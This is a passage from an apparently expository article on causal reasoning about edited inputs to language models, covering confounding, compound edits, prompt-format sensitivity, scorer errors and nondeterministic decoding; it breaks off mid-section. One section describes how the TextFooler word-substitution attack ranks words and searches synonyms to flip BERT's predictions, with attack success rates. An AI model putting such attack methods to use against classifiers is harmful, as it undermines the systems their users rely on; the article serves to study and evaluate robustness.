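# Input interventions and causal robustness in language models: confounding and missing causal models

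## What an edited input can and cannot show about a model

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write or classify text. An input intervention is an edit that a researcher makes to the model's input to see how the output changes. Researchers use these edits to test whether a model gives the same diagnosis to a man and a woman with the same symptoms, whether a change of wording causes errors, or whether the model can still do a sum when the numbers change. The method looks simple, because the researcher changes one thing, leaves the rest alone, and compares the outputs.

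An edit to a text seldom changes only one property. The property the researcher wants to change is the target factor. Any other change the edit makes, such as to the text's length or punctuation, is an off-target change, and an edit that changes both the target factor and other properties is a compound edit. If the model's output changes, the edit caused the change, but any claim about how much of it is due to the target factor depends on a causal model that the researcher may never have written down.

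Suppose a model scores restaurant reviews for enthusiasm and labels a review "enthusiastic" if its score is above 5. One review reads, "The noodles were great. We will come back." Robustness means that the output stays the same when a change should not matter, such as the correction of a typing error. Sensitivity means only that the output responds to a change, and whether it should respond depends on the task. A model that gave this review the same score after "great" became "awful" would be insensitive to a change that should matter. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), divides tests along the same lines. Invariance tests apply changes that have no causal bearing on the right answer, and sensitivity tests apply the smallest change that ought to reverse it.

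The most common measure of an edit's effect is the flip rate, the share of items on which the model's answer changes after the edit. If the model's label changes for 15 of 100 reviews, the flip rate is 15%. This measure is coarse. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model's probability for "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its output has changed, but the flip rate does not register the change because the answer is still "yes".

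### The review as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each of which a function computes from its direct causes and a noise term. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the version that most work on text borrows. For the review, let $T$ be the writer's temperament (0 for calm, 1 for excitable), $P$ the amount of food praise and $E$ the number of exclamation marks:

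$$P = f_P(T, U_P), \quad E = f_E(T, U_E), \quad X = g(P, E, U_X), \quad S = 3P + 2E$$

Here $X$ is the text, $S$ is the language model's score, and each $U$ stands for everything else that varies between reviews, including the noodles. The causal model can be drawn as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Arrows run from temperament to praise and to exclamation marks, from praise and exclamation marks to the text, and from the text to the score. There is no arrow between praise and exclamation marks.

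Temperament is a confounder in this graph, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. Suppose half the writers are calm, and their reviews, like the one above, have one unit of praise and no exclamation marks, and score 3. The other half are excitable and write "The noodles were truly great!! We will come back," which has two units of praise and two exclamation marks, and scores 10. Someone who only collects reviews and compares the two groups will find that one extra unit of praise goes with 7 extra points.

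Pearl's do-operator expresses a different comparison. $do(P = 2)$ means setting praise to 2 from outside, whatever the writer's temperament, while everything that does not depend on praise stays the same. In the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into $P$. With praise set to 2, a calm writer's review reads "The noodles were truly great. We will come back," and scores 6 instead of 3. Reducing the praise in an excitable writer's review lowers the score from 10 to 7. In both cases, one unit of praise changes the score by 3 points, and the other 4 points of the difference in the collected reviews came from punctuation.

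Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, wrote down the general form for documents. A set of concepts $C_0, \dots, C_k$ arises from a noise term, and a second function turns the concepts and more noise into the text:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad X = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_X)$$

Their example is political commentary. The politician under discussion influences which adjectives the author picks, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives partly measures a difference in politicians. They explicitly make the important assumption that one can intervene on a single concept and leave all the others unchanged. Satisfying that assumption in an actual edited article is much harder than stating it, because changing the politician also changes the topics, colleagues and adjectives.

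A variable that moves with praise may be a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another, rather than a confounder. Suppose that praise leads people to punctuate, so that a writer who adds a unit of praise also adds an exclamation mark. The graph then has an arrow from $P$ to $E$, and the exclamation mark is a mediator. The total effect of praise includes all the causal paths, so it is 5 points, with 3 through the words and 2 through the exclamation mark. The direct effect, with the mediator held fixed, is 3 points. An analyst usually wants to remove the influence of a confounder, but whether to remove the influence of a mediator depends on whether the question is about the total effect or the direct effect.

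### Exact strings are easy, concepts are not

In medicine or economics, researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes they want to compare. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from other patients. With a language model, the experimenter can run both the original review and the edited review from the same starting state and compare the scores. If the model picks its words partly at random, the experimenter can average over repeated runs. The experimenter alone decides which string the model receives, so the experiment is about as clean a test as possible of the claim that replacing one exact string with another changed the output by a given amount.

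Papers usually make claims about concepts such as gender, sentiment, politeness or surface wording, which a writer can express in many ways. To raise the praise in the noodle review by one unit, an editor could write "truly great", or "great and fresh", or add a sentence about the dumplings. Each version also changes something else, such as the rarity of the words, the length of a sentence or the number of dishes mentioned. Yang and colleagues point out that the edit is unambiguous as a replacement of tokens, the word pieces that a model receives as input. Its effect on how the model processes the whole prompt is underdetermined, because word choice, sentence structure and token statistics all change along with the intended attribute.

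Deleting words from a text does not reliably isolate the effect of a concept. An experimenter who removes every adjective from an article measures the effect of those adjectives, but as Feder and colleagues note in the *CausaLM* paper, the adjectives only partly express the more abstract concept of interest. They also note that after someone deletes a politician's name from a text, a classifier can probably still tell whom the text is about.

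Suppose a compound edit changes the original review, which has one unit of praise and no exclamation marks, to "The noodles were truly great! We will come back." This adds one unit of praise and one exclamation mark, and the score rises by 5, from 3 to 8. In the graph without an arrow between praise and exclamation marks, the effect of praise is 3, so a researcher who attributes the whole change to praise overstates its effect by two thirds.

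With a real model, the experimenter doesn't have the formula and sees only the change of 5. A model that gives 5 points for an exclamation mark and none for praise would produce the same change, as would one that does the reverse. The experimenter can add only the exclamation mark, observe a change of 2, and subtract that from 5 to get the effect of praise, but this assumes that the two effects add. Suppose the score were instead $3P + 2E + PE$, so that a mark counts for more in a review full of praise. One unit of praise would then be worth 3 points without the mark and 4 points with it, so there would be no single effect of praise to recover.

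If praise causes exclamation marks, 5 is a good answer because it is the total effect of praise. The two scores are the same in both cases, so the researcher cannot tell from them which graph applies.

### Two problems that share the name confounding

Papers in this area use "confounding" both for properties that occur together in the source data and for properties that change together in an edit, although these two problems need different remedies.

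Co-occurrence in the source data is confounding in the textbook sense. In their survey, Feder and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts a diagnosis from medical records. The records come from several hospitals, which differ both in how common the condition is and in how their doctors write, so the hospital is a common cause of the writing style and the diagnosis. The program learns the resulting correlation by relying on formatting markers that identify the hospital, and its accuracy drops at hospitals outside the training set.

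Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, treat the same problem for texts that people read. Language is "highly aliased", as they put it, meaning that its attributes correlate with one another: a machine-written text with factual errors may also be inflammatory, and readers react to both. They separate the natural effect of an attribute, which includes whatever usually accompanies it, from the isolated effect, which compares texts with and without the attribute while the rest of the language follows the same distribution $P^*$ in both groups. Write $a$ for the attribute, $a^c$ for the rest of the text and $Y$ for the reader's response, and the isolated effect is

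$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a = 1,\, a^c) - Y(a = 0,\, a^c)\,\big], \qquad a^c \sim P^*$$

For the noodle reviews, the natural effect of the second unit of praise is 7 and the isolated effect is 3. To estimate an isolated effect from existing texts, an analyst has to represent the rest of the text, and Lin and colleagues show that anything the representation leaves out can bias the estimate. But a richer representation may predict the attribute almost perfectly, leaving few comparable texts without the attribute. The noodle reviews are the extreme case, because no calm writer wrote "truly great" and every excitable writer used exclamation marks. No statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the praise from that of the exclamation marks.

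The main advantage of an input intervention is that the experimenter can write a review that is missing from the data. Because the experimenter assigns the string, no hidden common cause can link the choice of string to the output, so textbook confounding is not the main threat to these tests.

The main threat is the compound edit, which changes several things at once, and assigning strings does not remove it. Yang and colleagues use "confounding factor" in counterfactual prompts to mean that a model may respond to any modification, whatever its content. The problem is that the treatment itself combines several changes, not that a third variable affects both the edit and the output. For example, changing "great." to "truly great!" adds a word and also changes the punctuation. A researcher could apply that edit to ten thousand reviews in random order, and the average change would still be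 5.

When a language model writes the edit, it can also reproduce correlations from its training data. For example, a model asked to make a review more positive may also add exclamation marks, because the two go together in the natural reviews it learned from. The added exclamation marks are an off-target change in the test. The model under test may have learned the same correlation and treat exclamation marks as a sign of praise.

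### When the way of carrying out a treatment matters

Epidemiologists ran into the same difficulty long before anyone edited prompts. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as their example. Three surgeons perform the same operation with different skill, so "the effect of surgery" on a patient depends on who operates. Let $Y_j(a, k)$ be the outcome for person $j$ under treatment $a$ in version $k$. Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that the version makes no difference:

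$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for every person } j \text{ and all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a$$

If all ways of carrying out the intervention give the same outcome, one can write $Y_j(a)$ and speak of the effect of $a$. Otherwise, $Y_j(a)$ has no single value.

Treatment variation irrelevance is easy to confuse with consistency, the assumption that the outcome of a person who received treatment $a$ equals that person's potential outcome under $a$. Consistency can hold even when treatment variation irrelevance fails, provided that the notation keeps track of versions. For example, the observed outcome of a patient treated by surgeon 2 is that patient's potential outcome under surgeon 2. VanderWeele and Hernan add that versions also matter when interpreting randomised trials, and that a version may be irrelevant for one outcome and relevant for another. They also show that an average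 over versions can be a sensible quantity to estimate. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon, for instance, cares about the average over the surgeons that the hospital might assign.

The epidemiology paper *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses "compound treatment" for a treatment that can be implemented in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". Edits to text are also compound treatments, since there are many ways to, for example, raise the praise for noodles by one unit. The average effect over a set of rewrites is therefore specific to the mix of edits that a particular editor or rewriting program produced. A program that produced a different mix could get a different average from the same model.

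In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use a hypothetical case about cholesterol to show how badly an intervention can go wrong. Researchers observe that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
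|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor could set a patient's total cholesterol to medium through different combinations of HDL and LDL, with different results. In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL, and 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL. From their figures for how common each combination is, the probability works out at about 0.48 in the whole population and 0.61 among people whose total cholesterol happens to be medium, but neither number predicts the result of either intervention.

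They consider what an honest analyst could report: the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, an average weighted by beliefs about the underlying mix, or "can't tell". Reporting one possible value as though it were the only one would mislead, and they observe that a randomised trial does this. A trial of one diet gives one number, and nothing in the trial shows that the number depended on how the diet changed the two kinds of cholesterol. Likewise, a test with an edited prompt gives a flip rate, and nothing in the test shows that another wording of the same concept would have given a different one.

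Ambiguity is not always harmful. In a second version of their example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so both ways of reaching a medium level give a risk of 0.3. Treatment variation irrelevance then holds for heart disease, though it still fails for another disease that depends on HDL alone. Similarly, a claim about a concept can be valid even when the concept can be phrased in many ways, but the researcher has to find out whether the phrasings affect the output in question. With a language model, the researcher can test this.

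In a 2016 article entitled "Does water kill?", the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán advised researchers to keep specifying a causal question "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The title refers to the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to contaminated water. Lundberg (2019), in a set of teaching slides called *Versions of Treatment*, follows Hernán's question as it becomes more precise. It begins as whether drinking water kills, then becomes whether drinking a swig of fresh water kills, and later whether drinking a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September kills, compared with drinking only from other pumps, and without rehydration treatment once diarrhoea starts. Both the treatment and the alternative to it become more precise, whereas studies of edited prompts often leave the alternative vague.

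Not everyone accepts the advice. Hernán and a colleague argued that a claim about deaths from obesity means little until someone says how people would lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this standard would let epidemiologists study only interventions as causes, and not states such as obesity or high blood pressure. Pearl rejects the standard because he thinks causal relations exist independently of manipulations, which he treats in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* as merely a convenient way to investigate nature. As Lundberg presents Pearl's view, a correct causal graph already defines the effect, and the absence of hidden versions of the treatment is a theorem about the graph, whereas Hernán considers it an assumption. On this view, vagueness shows only that the graph is too coarse, and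 can be removed by adding detail, such as by splitting total cholesterol into HDL and LDL.

The disagreement between Hernán and Pearl matters less for edited text than for obesity. Hernán would ask the researcher to list the exact edits, and Pearl would ask for a graph detailed enough to include punctuation if punctuation affects the score. Both would object to a study that did neither. Hernán's request is unusually easy to meet here because every version of the treatment is a string in a file that anyone can read and run again. Yang and colleagues adopt three remedies from epidemiology: narrow the intervention until the differences between its versions no longer matter, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or report an average over versions and state the conditions under which that average is meaningful.

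### How the text would have been different

Drawing the graph is harder because the experimenter must decide which factors in the writing of a text depend on which others. A counterfactual text is the text as it would have been if only the target factor, and whatever depends on it, had been different. Suppose the target factor in the noodle review is the diner's opinion of the food, and the experimenter wants to make it negative. "The noodles were awful. We will come back" changes only the opinion, but a diner who hated the noodles would probably not have promised to return. The counterfactual text should drop the promise if it depends on the opinion, and keep it if the two are independent, perhaps because the diner lives next door. An editor without a graph makes this decision by intuition for each sentence.

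Grammar is a case where the dependencies are clear. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) changes the grammatical gender of nouns in Spanish sentences. When "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes feminine, the article and adjective must change too, giving "la programadora talentosa". The paper's causal graph treats these two extra changes as consequences of the noun's gender. Its program uses the sentence's grammatical structure to find the words that depend on the noun and re-inflects only those. By design, it leaves meaning alone, so a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies becomes one about a man who did. The result is odd as a description of the world, but it is the right counterfactual for the paper's question, which concerns grammatical gender apart from everything that usually goes with it. It would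 be the wrong counterfactual for studying how the text would read if its subject were a man.

Most edits come without a causal model of the text. In their survey, Feder and colleagues criticize automated rewriting as "generally not based on a formal counterfactual analysis" of how the text arose, which would require a model of the text's causes and consequences. Their example is converting American English to British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the meaning of a text is a consequence of where its author lives. If annotators decide by intuition, it is hard to say what a model has shown by passing the test. Rewriting can also create correlations that the original lacked. Annotators asked to remove negation from a set of sentences may all use the same substitute, and a model can then use that substitute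 to predict the answer, as it could use the negation before.

Rewriting programs have become far more fluent since that survey, but fluency was only part of the problem it described. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) prompts a language model to strengthen or weaken an attribute such as anger while preserving all other properties of the text. The paper acknowledges that such a prompt may not isolate one aspect of language, but reports that manual inspection found no significant bias. Inspection is worth doing because it can reveal what else changed, such as an added exclamation mark, but it cannot establish whether that change is part of the attribute. A reader who compares an angry post with a calm rewrite can see that the rewrite is shorter, but still needs a view on whether calm people write shorter posts.

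Interpreting a study that edits an input requires knowing three things. The first is everything that changed between the two texts, including changes the researcher did not intend. The second is the baseline for judging the size of the effect. The unedited text is the usual baseline, but a model that reacts to every edit will react to this one too, so Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with ordinary paraphrases. The third is the causal graph under which the difference in output counts as the effect of the target factor. In the noodle review, the choice of graph alone determines whether the answer is 3 or 5. If a researcher draws the graph, as Jin (2024) does for arithmetic problems in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, critics can dispute specific arrows in it.

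## Word substitutions and prompt formats: edits meant to preserve meaning

Researchers often edit a text in a way that should preserve its meaning, so they don't have to work out a counterfactual text. If someone swaps "great" for a synonym in the noodle review, or replaces a colon in the instructions with a line break, the right answer should stay the same, so a model whose answer changes looks fragile. But that conclusion doesn't follow if the synonym changed the meaning, the scoring program misread an output, or the model would have answered differently on a second try with the same text.

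### How TextFooler finds its edits

Much of the early evidence came from adversarial attacks, programs that search for an edit that makes a model answer wrongly. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced one called TextFooler and ran it against several text classifiers, including BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is tiny by current standards. TextFooler has access only to the classifier's predictions and confidence scores.

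It first ranks the words of the text by deleting each one in turn and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the confidence in the correct label $Y$ for text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ the text without the word $w$. The importance of the word is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If deleting a word is enough to change the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's importance score. It skips function words such as "the" and "when". In the noodle review, "great" would probably rank first.

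TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms whose word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's. It then discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model. If any remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word.

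One film review described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who were "totally estranged from reality". When TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", the classifier's prediction reversed. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on a set of short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%.

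These figures describe the worst edit the program could find, which can be far from typical. Jin and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, and BERT was still 68.3% accurate on the short film reviews. Even this version looked for a damaging synonym for each word, so random synonyms would presumably do even less harm. An attack's success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary rewording would change BERT's answer.

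### What readers made of the edits

Jin and colleagues checked their edits with human judges. On 100 film reviews, the judges' labels for the original and edited versions agreed 92% of the time, and the similarity score was 0.91 out of 1. They also list some failures. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler could change "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a sentence about a kid.

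In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) suspected that judges asked whether two texts are similar may say yes because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid edit. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier program called GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. One edit turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

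A classifier that calls the motorbike film bad is arguably right about the new text, but the attack counted its response as an error. The edit was a compound edit because it changed the opinion along with the wording. Edits also affected grammar: an automatic checker found more grammatical errors after the edit than before it in 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall.

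Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added the grammar checker. They had chosen these thresholds with the help of human ratings. Judges now rated the edits about 4 on average, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets. The last two columns below show the results of removing one of the strict filters while keeping the others.

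| Dataset | TextFooler | All strict filters | Without the word filter | Without the grammar filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 11.6% |

Grammatical errors were common, but they contributed little to the attack's success, which came mostly from loose synonyms. BERT still has some real fragility, since changing "film" to "films" in one review reversed its prediction. The strict filters may also reject some harmless edits, so the lower rates don't exactly measure BERT's robustness.

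Other evaluations from the period reached similar conclusions. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks fooled their target classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues combined human ratings of individual word swaps with a probabilistic analysis of four attack methods, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning.

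More recent attacks still have this problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the context, which antonyms often do. The program can also delete words. Human judges found that only 7% of its edits preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the judged edits targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, so the search may have changed the text more than usual to succeed. *LBA* (2026) compares several word-substitution attacks on BERT, using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as the rater. On edited film reviews, the attacks scored 61% to 66% for preserved meaning and 28% to 38% for fluency.

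*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports a more favourable result for synonym swaps in scientific papers. Readers with experience of academic writing had trouble finding the swaps even when they knew the text had been altered. But this tests whether an edit is noticeable, not whether it preserves meaning. A reader who sees only "we observed a modest effect" cannot tell that the original said "large".

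### Success rates depend on the search space

An attack succeeds on a text if its search finds at least one permitted edit that changes the label. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the set of permitted edits, or search space, as

$$S(x) = \{\,T(x) \mid C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every } j\,\}$$

where $T$ is a way of changing the text $x$ and each $C_j$ is a filter, such as a minimum similarity. With four substitutes for each of its eight words, the noodle review has $5^8 - 1 = 390{,}624$ edited versions before filtering. Loosening a filter adds candidates and removes none, so a thorough search can only succeed more often, although the classifier is the same.

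Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against BERT on Yelp reviews in three search spaces, which differed in where the substitutes came from and how they were filtered. The search succeeded on 39.5%, 63.2% and 93.2% of the reviews. In the first space, the success rates of ten search methods ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%, so the choice of space mattered more than the choice of method. In the most permissive space, the greedy search sent BERT about 3,700 queries per review. The most successful method there raised the success rate from 93.2% to 96.6%, but sent about 62,000 queries per review.

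A study that introduces a new search method and looser filters together doesn't show which of them improved the success rate. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat GeneticAttack by 95.8% to 70.0% on one dataset, but the two programs used different filters. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters on short film reviews, GeneticAttack's method did better, by 95.0% to 91.1% with TextFooler's filters and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. The two papers also disagree about the minimum word similarity in TextFooler's original filter, which Jin and colleagues give as 0.7 and Morris and colleagues give as 0.5.

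### Colons, capitals and spaces

Changes to a prompt's layout are much easier to defend as preserving meaning than changes to its wording. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models with FormatSpread, a tool that builds prompts from a small grammar. A field such as "Passage: [text]" consists of a label, a separator and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the label's capitalization, the separator, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options, but not the words.

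The study tested ten sampled prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. The spread, or accuracy under the best format minus accuracy under the worst, had a median of 7.5 percentage points across models and numbers of examples. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023. In one task, which asked for the type of stereotype in a short passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. For GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the median spread with 320 formats was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

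Formats that helped one model often hurt another. When one format scored worse than another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also scored worse with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Comparing two models in a single format can therefore favour one of them by accident.

As with attacks, the measured spread depends on how thorough the search is. Sclar and colleagues expected about 17% of tasks to gain at least 5 points of spread when the sample grew from 10 formats to 20. Spreads over different numbers of formats are therefore not directly comparable, and a spread is not the loss a typical user should expect from choosing a format carelessly.

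### Correct answers that the scorer missed

Changing a prompt's format can also change how a model phrases its answer. If the scoring program accepts only one phrasing, it can mark a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring errors account for much of the sensitivity that earlier papers reported.

They gave seven models six sets of questions, each with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format, and scored the results in two ways where possible. In the conventional method, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options for multiple-choice questions, and used fixed rules to extract the answer for open questions. In the alternative, they showed another language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked it whether the response was right.

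On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which cannot be right, since twelve scores with that standard deviation can span at most about 2.5 points.) With the judge, the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how similar the model rankings are from one template to another, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge.

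Some of Sclar and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they required the output to begin with the exact answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also correlated strongly with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong, so in many of the bad formats the models had not given a recognisable answer. For this reason, their main results rank the valid options by probability. Hua and colleagues object to that method too. It likely fails in part because a chat model may start its reply with "The answer is", and then the probability of "B" as the first word is a poor guide to the option it would choose. But Hua and colleagues used newer models and different templates and did not rescore the earlier outputs, so their paper does not show how much of the 76-point spread would remain with a better scorer.

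In a causal graph, the format affects the recorded score by two paths, one through the correctness of the answer and the other through its phrasing. A judge that ignores phrasing blocks the second path, which is appropriate for measuring what the model knows. But if a program has to read the output, an answer it can't read is a real failure, so the total effect is the one to measure. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) measures the two separately, as a range of accuracy and a range of the share of outputs that a program can parse. It also pads the prompts to the same number of characters so that length doesn't vary with format. Across 140,000 outputs, its four models differed sharply in their sensitivity.

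Scoring can also make a method look better than it is. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) began with an evaluation that required a boxed answer within 50 tokens. In a test of six prompt wordings, Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% with one wording and 34.8% with another. The paper changed the setup because its method, which selects which of a model's layers to run, could have raised the score just by fixing the answers' format.

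Hua and colleagues' average scores are very stable, but individual answers are less so. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, and for only 52% of the hardest science questions. One differing verdict in twelve is enough to fail this test, so a typical change of template flips far fewer than 27% of the answers. Still, an average can stay the same while some answers become right and others become wrong, so comparing averages can miss changes that a flip rate would count.

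### Newer models

Papers still treat prompt sensitivity as established, partly on old evidence. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls it "a well-documented phenomenon" and cites, among other results, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025 and since followed by several successors. They applied four groups of edits to six sets of multiple-choice questions. To check that the edits were harmless, they had a language model judge samples of every kind and human experts judge the riskiest ones. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, under the worst edit in each group, averaged over the six sets.

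| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters around the prompt, the edit closest to Sclar and colleagues' format changes, harm the two commercial models' performance much less than the small Llama model's. Typos still harm all three. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are probably worse than they would be with full reasoning. Paraphrases have only a small effect on the other two models, possibly because GPT-4o, which wrote them, turned awkward questions into standard English that is easier to answer, as Romanou and colleagues point out. This off-target change would hide any harm from the rewording.

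Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. But they ran each prompt only once, and a swap between two models with nearly equal scores is enough to change a ranking, so some of the swaps might have happened without any edit.

### Flips without any edit

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when someone asks whether the noodle review is enthusiastic. If the experimenter sends the identical prompt twice, the two answers differ with probability

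$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

On 100 such reviews, an edit that does nothing would produce a flip rate of about 18%.

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order depends on the chips and on how many requests they process together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a rounding difference changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter", after which the two texts may diverge. It cites the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying batches of requests as a main reason why public services give different answers to the same prompt.

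Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so its top choice changed. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups on a set of 30 competition problems, where each problem is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero on the competition problems and close to zero on the larger set.

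More precise arithmetic is slower and needs more memory, and less demanding remedies can be incomplete. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes one that narrows the gap between number formats and reduces speed by less than 4%, but it does not guarantee identical outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes specially written software that produces identical outputs whatever the batch.

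Hardware can reintroduce confounding in the standard sense. If a researcher runs all the original prompts on one machine and all the edited prompts on another, the machine affects the outputs and is correlated with the edit. Running both versions in random order on the same setup removes that correlation.

### Separating the edit from the rerun

Flip rates do not add, so subtracting how often the answer changes between two runs of the original prompt is a poor way to correct the edit's flip rate. If the probability of "yes" is $p$ before the edit and $q$ after it, independent runs of the two prompts differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The table applies this formula to a few cases, and its last column gives the flip rate when both runs use the same random draws.

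| $p$ (original) | $q$ (edited) | Flip rate, independent draws | Flip rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 30% |

In the third row, the edit has a real effect but produces fewer flips than sending the original prompt twice. In the fourth, the edit raises the probability of "yes" by 30 percentage points, but the flip rate with independent draws is 50%, the same as with no edit. Running each version many times and comparing the shares of "yes" avoids this problem, because the difference between the shares estimates $q - p$ directly.

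Romanou and colleagues' measure of brittleness has a similar weakness, which they acknowledge. They split the variance of correct and incorrect answers $Y$ into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from variation within the same question across edits:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

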